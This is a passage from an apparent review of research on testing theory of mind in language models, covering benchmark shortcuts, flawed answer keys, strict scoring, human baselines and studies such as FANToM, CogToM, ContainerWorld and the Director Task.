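| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.0–35.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, supervised | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, reinforcement with reasoning | ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM, reinforcement with reasoning | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 |

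The big gain in the top row is the least impressive because ToMi and Hi-ToM both use template stories about people entering rooms, leaving them and moving things, so a rule that works on one may well work on the other. When the new test was less similar to the training benchmark, models trained on the benchmarks with shortcuts gained nothing or got worse.

Zhong and colleagues had more success when they trained a model on a benchmark that had passed their audit and rewarded it for right answers after written reasoning. To check what it had learned, they changed a word or two in a story so that the right answer flipped, for instance from "like" to "dislike". On OpenToM, these changes lowered the accuracy of the model trained with rewards from 89 to 81 per cent, and that of the supervised model from 83 to 66.

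The gains carry over to other benchmarks only to a limited extent. Training on OpenToM raised the model's score by 43 points on OpenToM itself, 9 on ExploreToM and 3 on ToMATO. The ExploreToM gain is less convincing evidence of transfer because that benchmark has shortcuts of its own. All these experiments used small models, and a larger one might learn something more general from the same data.

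### Forty-one open models

Another way to deal with surface cues is to balance them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve stories in which someone moves an object, each in sixteen versions. The main character either sees the move or doesn't. Each location comes first in half of the versions and last in half, and every story mentions both locations twice. A model that always picked the first or the most recent location would therefore be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

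They tested 41 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a story up to a final phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and they compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible endings:

$$\text{log odds} = \log \frac{P(\text{old location})}{P(\text{new location})}$$

They counted a model as sensitive to what John knew if this number was reliably lower when he had seen the move. Fourteen of the 41 models (34 per cent) met that standard, which is modest because a model can shift in the right direction and still favour the wrong location. The models favoured the right location 56 per cent of the time on average, and the best model did so 74.5 per cent of the time. Of 613 people who each completed one story, 82.7 per cent chose the right location.

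The 34 per cent figure depends on the sample and would have been higher with fewer small models. On average, accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The leading closed models would probably have done better, but Trott and colleagues left them out because outsiders can't check what went into their training.

Because the obvious cues were balanced, the fourteen models' sensitivity is harder to dismiss than a high score on ToMi. The models may still have relied on something simpler than belief, such as whether John was in the room.

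In the study, both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the", probably because speakers often use "thinks" when they suspect that someone is wrong. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models. People therefore use surface cues as well as reasoning about what John knows, and evidence that a model uses a cue doesn't show that it uses nothing else.

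## Answer keys, question formats and human baselines

Even if a model uses no surface cues, its score can be misleading because the answer key may contain mistakes, the question format may be harder than the reasoning it is meant to test, or the people it is compared with may have taken an easier test. All three problems affect FANToM, a benchmark on which current models still appear to trail people by a wide margin.

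### Who knows about Linda's dog?

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built *FANToM* by having a language model write 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one of them, Kailey leaves to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The questions are about what Kailey missed. Most of the questions ask what a particular person knows or believes, so they fall under the single-agent case even though several people are talking.

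Kim and colleagues ask about each missed fact in six ways. The table shows F1 scores for the yes/no questions and the percentage of correct answers for the others.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-4 (June 2023) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | 65.3 | Not asked |
| Belief, two options | The same, with two answers to choose from | 73.3 | 93.8 |
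| List who can answer | Who knows the breed of Linda's dog? | 37.8 | 90.6 |
| List who has the information | Who knows that it is a golden retriever? | 36.4 | 90.6 |
| Yes or no, can answer | Does David know the breed? | 85.9 | Not asked |
| Yes or no, has the information | Does Sally know that it is a golden retriever? | 90.3 | Not asked |
| All of these except the free answer | | 12.3 | 87.5 |

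Every question depends on who was there when Linda described her dog, but GPT-4 did far better when asked about one person at a time than when asked for a list.

Part of the gap between yes/no and list questions comes from how they are scored. A random guess is right half the time on a yes/no question but only one time in sixteen on a list drawn from four people, because the list must include everyone who knows and nobody else. A model that judges each person correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, will get about 66 per cent of these lists right.

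GPT-4 got fewer than 40 per cent right, so the arithmetic can't fully explain the difficulty. A yes/no question also names the person to consider, whereas a list question requires the model to consider everyone. The errors of 2023 models were mostly to include people who had missed the information. Asking for written reasoning made this error less common, but most models then left out more people who did know.

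Yes/no questions are also unreliable if the answers are unbalanced. *CogRSI* (2026) notes that the right answer to every mental-state question in SimpleToM is "No", so a model that always says "No" scores 100 per cent. Even if every answer in the key is correct, the score doesn't show whether a model can infer mental states unless the test also includes true-belief controls.

### One slip and the set is lost

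The bottom row of the table shows FANToM's strict score. A model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly. Kim and colleagues designed it to catch what they call illusory theory of mind, where a model answers one question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning.

A strict score is sensitive to small, unrelated slips. If a model gives $n$ answers and each is right with probability $p$, the chance that all of them are right is

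$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n$$

With four people in the conversation, a set has at least eleven questions: one on belief, two that require a list and eight yes/no questions. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would answer all eleven correctly 57 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues asked people only three kinds of question, and people with the same accuracy would answer all three correctly 86 per cent of the time.

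This overstates the unfairness. Someone who correctly lists Linda, David and Sally is unlikely to then say that David doesn't know, which is why Kim and colleagues considered the yes/no questions redundant for people. But a model has to answer them, and it fails the whole set if it misreads one question or formats one answer badly.

Results from *CogRSI* suggest that such slips matter. With a plain prompt, the system it tested got 63.5 per cent of FANToM's belief questions right, but only 7.8 per cent of sets under an even stricter score that includes the free answers. Sampling six answers and keeping the most common one raised the strict score to 18.2 per cent. Repeated sampling would help little if the model consistently made the same mistake about who knows what.

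### The 2026 rerun

A 2026 rerun of FANToM used 174 of its 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and question types. GPT-5.5 got 67.4 per cent of the sets entirely right, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 per cent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3 per cent and people scored 87.5 per cent.

The models have clearly improved, but probably by less than those numbers suggest. GPT-4 scored 12.3 when it had to answer immediately and 26.6 when it could reason step by step. Another version of GPT-4, from October 2023, scored 4.1 and 14.8 respectively. Even in 2023, a much smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained on other FANToM conversations reached 53.7, so a score in the fifties doesn't require a frontier model.

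The rerun also changed the grading method. The original grader searched yes/no answers for phrases such as "does not know" and checked which of two reference answers each free answer was closer to in meaning. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, instead. This is sensible, because a program that searches for names may reject a good answer such as "everyone except Kailey". But GPT-5.4-nano can also make mistakes, and the scores for people and GPT-4 still come from the old method, so some of the rise may be due to a more forgiving grader.

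For one system, *CogRSI* found that the old official grader's summary score was higher than the score calculated from the grader's question-by-question results.

The human figure is the least certain. Eleven computer science students answered 32 sets, with one student per set, and got 28 sets entirely right. With so few sets, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 72 to 95 per cent, compared with about 60 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.5. People are probably still ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 20 points, and newer models may have narrowed it.

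### Two real errors and a disputed one

In the rerun, models were still much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who knows something. Some of their wrong answers were clear mistakes. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins the conversation only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 counted Nathaniel among those who knew about the volunteering, because Josue had told "the group".

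GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake. Tatianna says she has used her own difficulties to help others, and Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. Cash is present throughout, but GPT-5.5 left him off the list because he never confirmed that he had taken this in. That standard is too strict because it would exclude almost anyone who listens without speaking.

In a different case, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition.

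According to the answer key, Collin doesn't, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that he does, because he seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. The model's answer is arguably better, because if Collin thinks the woman in front of him is Elena, he will assume she remembers what he told Elena.

Such muddles are likely because Kim and colleagues told the language model that each character who joins a conversation "comes back after leaving". Characters can therefore announce that they are back when they first appear.

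Other answers are debatable for subtler reasons. In another conversation, Anna says she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then arrives and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with songs. Gina might believe that, or she might have no idea how Anna got through her hardest workouts. With two options, a reader can work out which answer is marked correct, but in a free answer, "Gina doesn't know" would be reasonable.

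Crowdworkers checked the answers to the two-option questions, and Kim and colleagues removed the sets that the workers marked as wrong, roughly 8.6 per cent of the total. Nobody has published a count of the disputed answers that remain. If even 5 per cent of the sets contained one, a perfect reasoner might score no more than 95 on the strict measure.

### Repairing BigToM and MMToM-QA

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on FANToM, found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM while testing a method called Thought Tracing for *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. They had 510 online participants judge 600 BigToM items again and kept the 249 with more than 90 per cent agreement.

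Kim and colleagues checked the other 351 items by hand and found that they often had incoherent stories or debatable answers, though some may have been valid but hard. Average agreement depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type of question | Agent's belief is true | Agent's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| From what she saw to what she believes | 78 | 94 |
| From what she saw to what she will do | 90 | 69 |
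| From what she did to what she believes | 68 | 79 |

A filter that keeps only near-unanimous items therefore removes difficult questions along with faulty ones. It will discard many of the questions in the bottom row, which leave room for doubt even when they are sound.

Every model scored above 93 per cent on the 249 remaining items without special prompting, so the models can answer questions people find obvious. The results don't show that the models have overcome GPT-4's trouble with reasoning backwards from actions, and scores this high no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

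MMToM-QA's simulator sometimes puts things in strange places, such as a remote control in a fridge. An observer who knows where people keep remote controls will initially think it unlikely that someone would look for one there, and in inverse planning that expectation affects the answer. Kim and colleagues replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, so that a person might look for Object E in Room C. This removes the misleading expectations, but also the useful ones an observer would rely on in a real kitchen.

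### Thought Tracing

Thought Tracing is a relative of the inverse planners described earlier, but it keeps its guesses in ordinary sentences. It follows one person through a text:

1. It separates what the person does from what happens around her, and a language model works out what she perceived at each step.
2. The model writes four guesses about what she is thinking, with equal weight.
3. At each new step, it updates every guess in the light of what she has now seen.
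4. When she acts, it rates how likely the action would be under each guess, on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and adjusts the weights.
5. If a few guesses have nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones.
6. At the end, it summarises the weighted guesses for each step.

To decide when to drop guesses, the method calculates an effective number of guesses, normally

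$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of guess $i$. Four equal weights give 4. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2, so the method would resample.

It does all this without access to the benchmark's question. A model then answers the question using the story and the trace. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | With Thought Tracing | With Thought Tracing and written reasoning |
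|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | 59.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| BigToM, filtered | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FANToM, strict score | 11.1 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| MMToM-QA, with letters | 56.5 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

Working out what the person perceived helped most. Without that step, GPT-4o lost 16 to 17 points on the first and third benchmarks. On MMToM-QA, nearly all the gain came from belief questions, where scores rose from 74.5 to 93.1 per cent, while scores on goal questions rose only from 39.8 to 42.9. When someone kept passing an object without touching it, the models tended to guess that she was looking for it, much as GPT-4V had with Mary and the bag of chips.

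The FANToM row also shows how much a strict score depends on the way a model answers. Written reasoning alone, without Thought Tracing, raised GPT-4o's score from 11.1 to 40.7. Kim and colleagues report that the reasoning models scored significantly lower without extra instructions on how to format their answers. Anyone who left out those instructions would have concluded that the models were worse at understanding people.

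### Which people, and how many

A benchmark's human score depends first on who answers. For ToMBench, a broad test in Chinese and English, the question writers agreed on 99.4 per cent of the answers after checking each other's questions and discussing their disagreements. That figure is closer to what a careful expert could achieve. Twenty graduate students who had no such discussions and no tutorial scored 85.4 per cent, which is closer to what an educated newcomer gets on a first try.

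Inattention also lowers human scores. Someone who guesses on one in ten two-option questions loses about five percentage points, however well she understands other people. The loss is larger under strict scoring, where one wrong answer fails a whole set of questions.

Researchers also have to choose between scoring people individually and pooling their answers. If five people are each right 85 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 97 per cent of the time. Individuals scored 93 per cent on MMToM-QA and 91 per cent on AGENT, while their pooled answers were right every time on both.

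A score of 95 would therefore be above the average individual human score on both benchmarks but below the majority-vote score. Individual scores are the better comparison for a model that will replace one person's judgement. Majority votes are better for checking the answer key, because they remove most careless errors and leave the questions on which people really disagree.

In ToMBench, people answered each question once, but Chen and colleagues gave every model except GPT-4 the question five times with the answer options shuffled, and counted its most frequent choice. A model that picks the right option in three of the five orders therefore gets full marks for that question. It would get 60 per cent in CogToM, a newer benchmark that averages over five orders.

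### Eight tasks and forty-six

ToMBench has 2,860 questions covering eight psychological tasks and 31 abilities. Fan and colleagues' comparison lists 5,330, apparently because it counts most of the questions twice. In early 2024, the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3 per cent, 10.1 points below the students who served as the human baseline. When Chen and colleagues gave credit for a story only if every question about it was answered correctly, the students' score fell by 13.6 points and the gap grew to 16.2.

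The students scored 97.1 per cent on hints, 86.8 on false beliefs and 70.0 on persuasion. GPT-4 beat them on false beliefs, probably because those stories follow a familiar template.

An example in CogToM suggests why people disagree about persuasion. In its version of the story about Xiao Hong and the noisy amusement park, the expected answer is that she should look for evidence that the park has reduced its noise. Another option is to suggest going on a weekday, when the park is quieter. That also meets her father's objection, and many parents would find it more persuasive. Its only drawback is that she wants to go today.

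A model's low score is more convincing evidence of failure when people agree on the answer. In one ToMBench story, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. Tinklo sways and bends down, and the question asks what it may be imitating. Because Tinklo doesn't know about plants, the answer can't be a sunflower or someone smelling a rose. People got 93.3 per cent of questions like this right, while the two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7 and 3.3 per cent of the English ones right. GPT-4 evidently answered according to what the movements looked like to the reader, without accounting for what Tinklo could know.

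CogToM is much larger, with 8,513 questions covering 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the items and drafted their answers, and it was also one of the 22 models that Tong and colleagues tested on the benchmark. Two trained annotators then answered each item independently, and a third expert settled disagreements. The benchmark has no separate human score, only the rate at which the two annotators agreed.

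The table lists the average accuracy of all the models next to that rate. The last column gives the share of items that Tong and colleagues corrected or discarded because the question or GPT-5.1's answer had a defect.

| Task | Models | Annotators agreed | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with several desires | About 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Someone whose tastes differ from yours | About 60 | 100 | 0 |
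| What the reader of a letter already knows | Over 70 | 86.1 | 5.0 |
| What someone lacking one sense would mistake an object for | About 50 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| What someone sees from the opposite side | Below 30 | 93.6 | 9.3 |

Flawed questions are unlikely to explain the low score on differing tastes. The score on missing senses is less informative, because the annotators disagreed on three items in ten. Tong and colleagues take it as a sign that models struggle with what others perceive, but some of the difficulty may come from the questions that remained after the clean-up.

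Errors also appear elsewhere. In the English version of one example, Xiao Ming drags Xiao Hong onto a roller coaster, where he screams and she shuts her eyes. Both questions ask how Xiao Ming feels, but the expected answers are excitement for the first and fear for the second, so the second question should be about Xiao Hong.

### What the average hides

Most of the models' scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language fell between 80 and 95 per cent. Scores on beliefs and knowledge varied widely between models, and the median on perception was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that scored 20 per cent on the two perception tasks and 85 on the other 44 would still average 82, which would hide its below-chance performance at working out what other people see.

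We should be careful about how we interpret this failure, though. In one perception question, a die has pictures instead of numbers, and opposite faces add up to seven. You see the sun, on face one, and have to say what the person across the table sees. The answer is the snowflake, on face six. Answering requires some understanding of another viewpoint, but more knowledge of dice. The other perception task asks how four objects on a table look from another side. Its 300 questions come from five templates with the nouns swapped, so a model that fails one template will fail dozens of questions.

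Having to answer without written reasoning probably hurt the models most here. People can mentally rotate the table before answering, but a model that can't write out its reasoning has little chance to do the equivalent.

GPT-5.1's results on two other tasks are harder to explain by geometry. It scored 96 per cent on recognising emotions that people hide, but 62 per cent on judging what people know from what they have seen, which children usually master first. Tong and colleagues conclude that models probably imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. The reversed order suggests that models learn these skills differently from children, although the tests are not quite the same, since a child watches someone look into a box and a model reads a sentence about it.

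## Whether one model of the person lies behind the answers

If we predict that Nadia will open the fridge and later explain why she did, we base both answers on the same idea of what she wants and thinks. A language model might give the same two answers without relying on a shared idea of her, by matching the prediction to one kind of story and the explanation to another. If GPT-5.1 worked this way, its uneven scores on CogToM would be less surprising, but a score on one kind of question can't show whether it does.

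### Kosinski's dilemma

In an early version of his paper on false-belief tasks, Kosinski argued that the models' success would be remarkable however we explained it. His argument has four steps:

1. Language models pass tasks that psychologists use to test for theory of mind in people.
2. They do this either by attributing beliefs to the characters or by exploiting patterns in language that nobody knew about.
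3. If they attribute beliefs, they have theory of mind.
4. If they exploit patterns, people may be passing the tasks in the same way, so a pass doesn't show theory of mind in people either.

So either the models have theory of mind, or psychologists need to re-examine decades of research.

The first step is safe for the classic tasks, but the second is too simple because a model could do both. In a later version, Kosinski accepts that memories of similar stories and patterns in language probably explain some of the answers.

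The fourth step is the weakest, because whether a test works depends on who takes it. A driver who has memorised an eye chart can pass with poor sight, but the chart still works for other drivers.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make the same point with the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. A child or animal that then touches its own forehead has presumably recognised itself. An engineer could build a robot whose only rule is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is invalid for children.

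The robot example refutes the fourth step but doesn't show that language models resemble the robot. The robot would fail a simple control, because it would also touch its forehead when it saw a dot on someone else's. Kosinski's tasks include such controls, and in the later version he relies mostly on them. A model that had only learned to expect characters to be mistaken would fail when the character looks inside the bag.

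He also points out that the eleven models' scores on the two types of task (the bag of popcorn and the cat in the basket) correlated at 0.98, which suggests to him that one ability lies behind both. This is weak evidence, because the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would improve together over that range.

### The same answers or the same method

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose people infer mental states $M$ from actions $A$ by some process $f$, and a language model infers $M'$ from the same actions by a process $f'$:

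$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

Some researchers ask whether the model gives the same answers as people ($M' = M$), and others ask whether it reaches them in the same way ($f' = f$). A lookup table of products would pass a multiplication test under the first standard and fail it under the second. According to Hu and colleagues, most studies that attribute theory of mind to models show that the answers match, while most that deny it use altered stories to show that the method differs. Both conclusions can be correct because they rest on different standards.

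The second standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. People may have a theory of how mental states cause actions and use it to reason back from actions to mental states, as in inverse planning. They may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or read some mental states fairly directly from how someone moves. A machine could also have a good theory of mind that works differently from ours.

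One way to compare how people and language models make decisions is to fit mathematical descriptions of decision-making to their choices. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 251 people and 2,099 language-model players in two games. In one game, an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee might repeat whatever has brought good results, predict what the employer will do from past choices, or also allow for how her own choices influence the employer. The last of these descriptions fitted people's choices best.

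The language models also showed signs of reasoning about the opponent, though this varied a lot between models. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to more sophisticated opponents and did better than people. This method reveals more about the process than a test score does, but it can only compare the descriptions that the researchers thought to try.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, which had published Kosinski's study. They cite Morgan's Canon, a rule of thumb from animal research that recommends explaining behaviour by simpler faculties where possible. They acknowledge that the rule may lack justification, but want researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting models with theory of mind.

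Pang and colleagues think developers probably trained newer models on false-belief tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. They suggest that a model trained this way would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance when the container is transparent. Models have often made that mistake, but they could also have learned it from ordinary stories. The sudden rise isn't much evidence of special training either, since general improvements in a model could also cause it.

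Pang and colleagues also argue that models learn from text and feedback from people who have a theory of mind, so recognising patterns in this material may be enough to pass. Kosinski had already accepted part of this argument. He thinks models may have developed theory of mind *because* they learned from stories about people with different beliefs, and that children seem to learn partly in this way too. Learning from patterns is therefore compatible with having theory of mind. The important question is whether a model learned something that still works when the patterns change, and Pang and colleagues propose testing models on tasks with a radically different structure. Kosinski doesn't appear to have published a reply.

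### Fruit and films

Muchovej and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, built a test along these lines. They take the word "theory" seriously: someone with a theory of mind has one causal model of how mental states produce actions, and uses it both to predict and to explain. Such a model should have three properties:

- **Coherence:** It combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way to predict actions.
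- **Abstractness:** It works the same way when the setting changes but the logic of the situation doesn't.
- **Consistency:** The mental states it infers from an action are ones that would lead it to predict that action.

Only the coherence test compares the model with a human-like standard, so a model with a strange or mistaken theory could still pass the other two tests.

In the first setting, ContainerWorld, Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about each, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Two containers with three possible contents give nine combinations of beliefs and nine of actual contents. With three possible sets of desires, that makes

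$$9 \times 3 \times 9 = 243$$

stories. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open in each one and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

The actual contents should not affect the prediction, because Jason doesn't know them. The 243 stories therefore contain only 27 different problems, each repeated with nine sets of facts. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he likes. He thinks this in 4 of the 27 problems, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85 per cent of the time.

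Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several sets of rules. One set took account of beliefs, desires and costs, and others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with the full set. They agreed less with the rule of always choosing the box, because GPT-4o sometimes correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room. This is some evidence of coherence, although the test is easy.

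The second setting, MovieWorld, replaces fruit with films and walking with waiting. Someone at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each lasts two hours, so she can't see both. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. She doesn't speak the local language, but she has beliefs about which is which. Every story about Jason has a counterpart in MovieWorld.

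GPT-4o's answers again fit the full set of rules best, though less closely than before. The next best set left out beliefs. The table shows how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last three rows, Muchovej and colleagues gave the model the action and asked for the missing mental states.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Stories in each world | Correlation between worlds | 95 per cent interval |
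|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Belief | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Desire | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| Belief and desire together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds, because such a model should give correlations close to 1.

That standard is probably too high, because the two worlds aren't quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, a box with both fruits is as good as a box of apples, since he can take an apple. But someone who dislikes romance can't skip the romantic half of a film, so she might sensibly wait for a pure action film where Jason would settle for the mixed box. Two of the 27 problems are like this. A perfectly consistent reasoner who expected her to wait in both would give answers that correlate at only about 0.78. GPT-4o's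 correlation for actions, 0.48, is still well below that.

The figure for desires is harder to interpret. Jason may open the nearer box only to avoid a longer walk, so his choice often reveals little about what he likes. An observer then has to rely on assumptions about what people generally like, and those assumptions may differ between fruit and films.

### Why predictions and inferences should agree

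The test of consistency stays within one world, so it avoids these problems. Anyone who predicts actions from a causal model has already committed herself to certain inferences, since they follow by Bayes' rule from her predictions and from how likely she thought each mental state was beforehand. Suppose Jason likes only apples and thinks there are some in the basket. An observer gives him a 5 per cent chance of crossing the room if he thinks the box holds apples, and a 90 per cent chance if he thinks it holds oranges. She considers the two beliefs equally likely. If he crosses the room, the probability that he thinks the box holds oranges has to be

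$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.5}{0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.95$$

If she answers that he probably thinks the box holds apples, her prediction and her explanation don't come from the same model of Jason.

This also applies to a mistaken theory. An observer who thinks people love long walks will predict that Jason crosses the room whatever he believes, so she should learn nothing about his beliefs when he crosses it.

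Muchovej and colleagues worked out what GPT-4o's predictions implied about Jason's mental states and compared this with its direct answers. They also ran a more lenient test that checked only whether the mental states GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. On both tests and in both worlds, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected.

Muchovej and colleagues describe GPT-4o's predictions and inferences as unrelated, which is a stronger claim than saying they fall short of near-perfect agreement. GPT-4o may also have a reasonable model of how people act but be bad at using it to infer mental states from actions. AutoToM's results suggest this, because GPT-4o did much better when ordinary arithmetic handled that step. BigToM showed that people also find these inferences harder than predictions, and Muchovej and colleagues didn't measure how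 consistent people are.

The study is also limited to GPT-4o, tested in November 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on a newer model. A reasoning model could write out each possible belief and check which one explains the action, so it might well be more consistent.

Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to fail in a similar way, because models struggle to recover causes from statistical regularities. Tiehen goes further in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, arguing that language models can't have a theory of mind because it is a causal theory and they can't learn or understand causal relations at all. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but whether models can learn or understand causal relations is partly a question for experiment. If a newer model passed the tests of abstractness and consistency, that would be evidence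 that they can.

### The director and the triangles

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two very different tasks to look for an ability common to both.

In the Director Task, the model sees a picture of a small, a medium and a large block. A partition hides the large one from a director, who asks for the largest block to be moved. He must mean the medium block, which is the largest he can see. The table shows the number of correct answers in twelve such scenes.

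| Model | Which blocks can he see? | Which block should move? | Which should move, asked after what he can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

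Most models could often say what the director saw but did not use it when choosing a block, and in 78 per cent of cases they picked the hidden one. Several did much better if the prompt first made them work out his view. When the director could see every block, all seven models tested got at least eleven of the twelve scenes right, so the failure wasn't due to misperceiving the blocks or confusing their sizes. The main scores are for answers without written reasoning, and several models did much better when they reasoned in writing.

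The other task uses short silent animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one follows the other or both drift at random. The models described what was happening, and three other language models scored each description for how much intention it attributed (0 to 5) and how well it fitted the clip (0 to 3). On the clips about persuading, mocking and deceiving, the nine models averaged 2.3 for intention and 0.9 for fit. In an earlier study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and 1.7, and autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5.

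No model scored closer to typical adults than to autistic adults on both tasks. Eight scored closer to typical adults on the Director Task and closer to autistic adults on the triangles task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities vary by task and don't match any one group of people. They stress that the comparison is between scores and isn't a diagnosis.

The comparison on the Director Task is misleading because it uses the gap between the first two columns of the table. Typical adults have a gap of about 44 percentage points, since they also tend to reach for things the director can't see. Kimi K2.6 comes closest to them, with a gap of 42 points, because it did badly on both questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro got everything right, so its gap is zero and it counts as less like a typical adult.

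The triangles results are also hard to interpret because people watched moving films, while the models saw sixteen stills in a grid. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, the average scores hardly changed. A model that can't tell a scene of coaxing from the same scene in reverse is probably missing the movement, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it understands intentions.

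The raw scores are still evidence against a single ability that models apply wherever they need it. Most of the models had the relevant fact about the director but didn't use it a moment later. But people can show a similar gap between having a fact and using it, and nobody concludes from adults' errors on the Director Task that they lack a theory of mind. ContainerWorld and MovieWorld are a better test of whether models have a single ability, because the setting changes while the reasoning stays nearly the same.

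### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes its input. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes to decode what a story's protagonist believes and, separately, what an all-knowing reader would believe. The reader's belief was generally easier to decode. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could also distinguish combinations of beliefs in models that process video.

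So these models encode what the character knows as well as the facts. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The probe may also detect something simpler that goes with a false belief, such as the character being out of the room.

To find out what a model uses, researchers change its activity and see whether its answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced one mechanism this way. Take a story in which Ana fills a jug with tea and Ben fills a bottle with juice. The mechanism works roughly as follows:

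1. The model gives each character, object and content an internal tag based on its order in the story.
2. It stores the tags for Ana, the jug and the tea together.
3. When a question asks what Ana thinks is in the jug, the model uses her tag and the jug's to find the tag for the content, and then the word "tea".
4. If the story states that Ana can see Ben, the model creates another tag for this relation and uses it to add what Ben did to her beliefs.

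The last step is the most interesting here because it connects what a person can see with what she believes. Prakash and colleagues describe their work as a step towards explaining how models reason about minds.

### False beliefs and old photographs

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether such mechanisms are specific to minds. They compared three kinds of problem:

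- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph:** A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** A Python program makes a copy of a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

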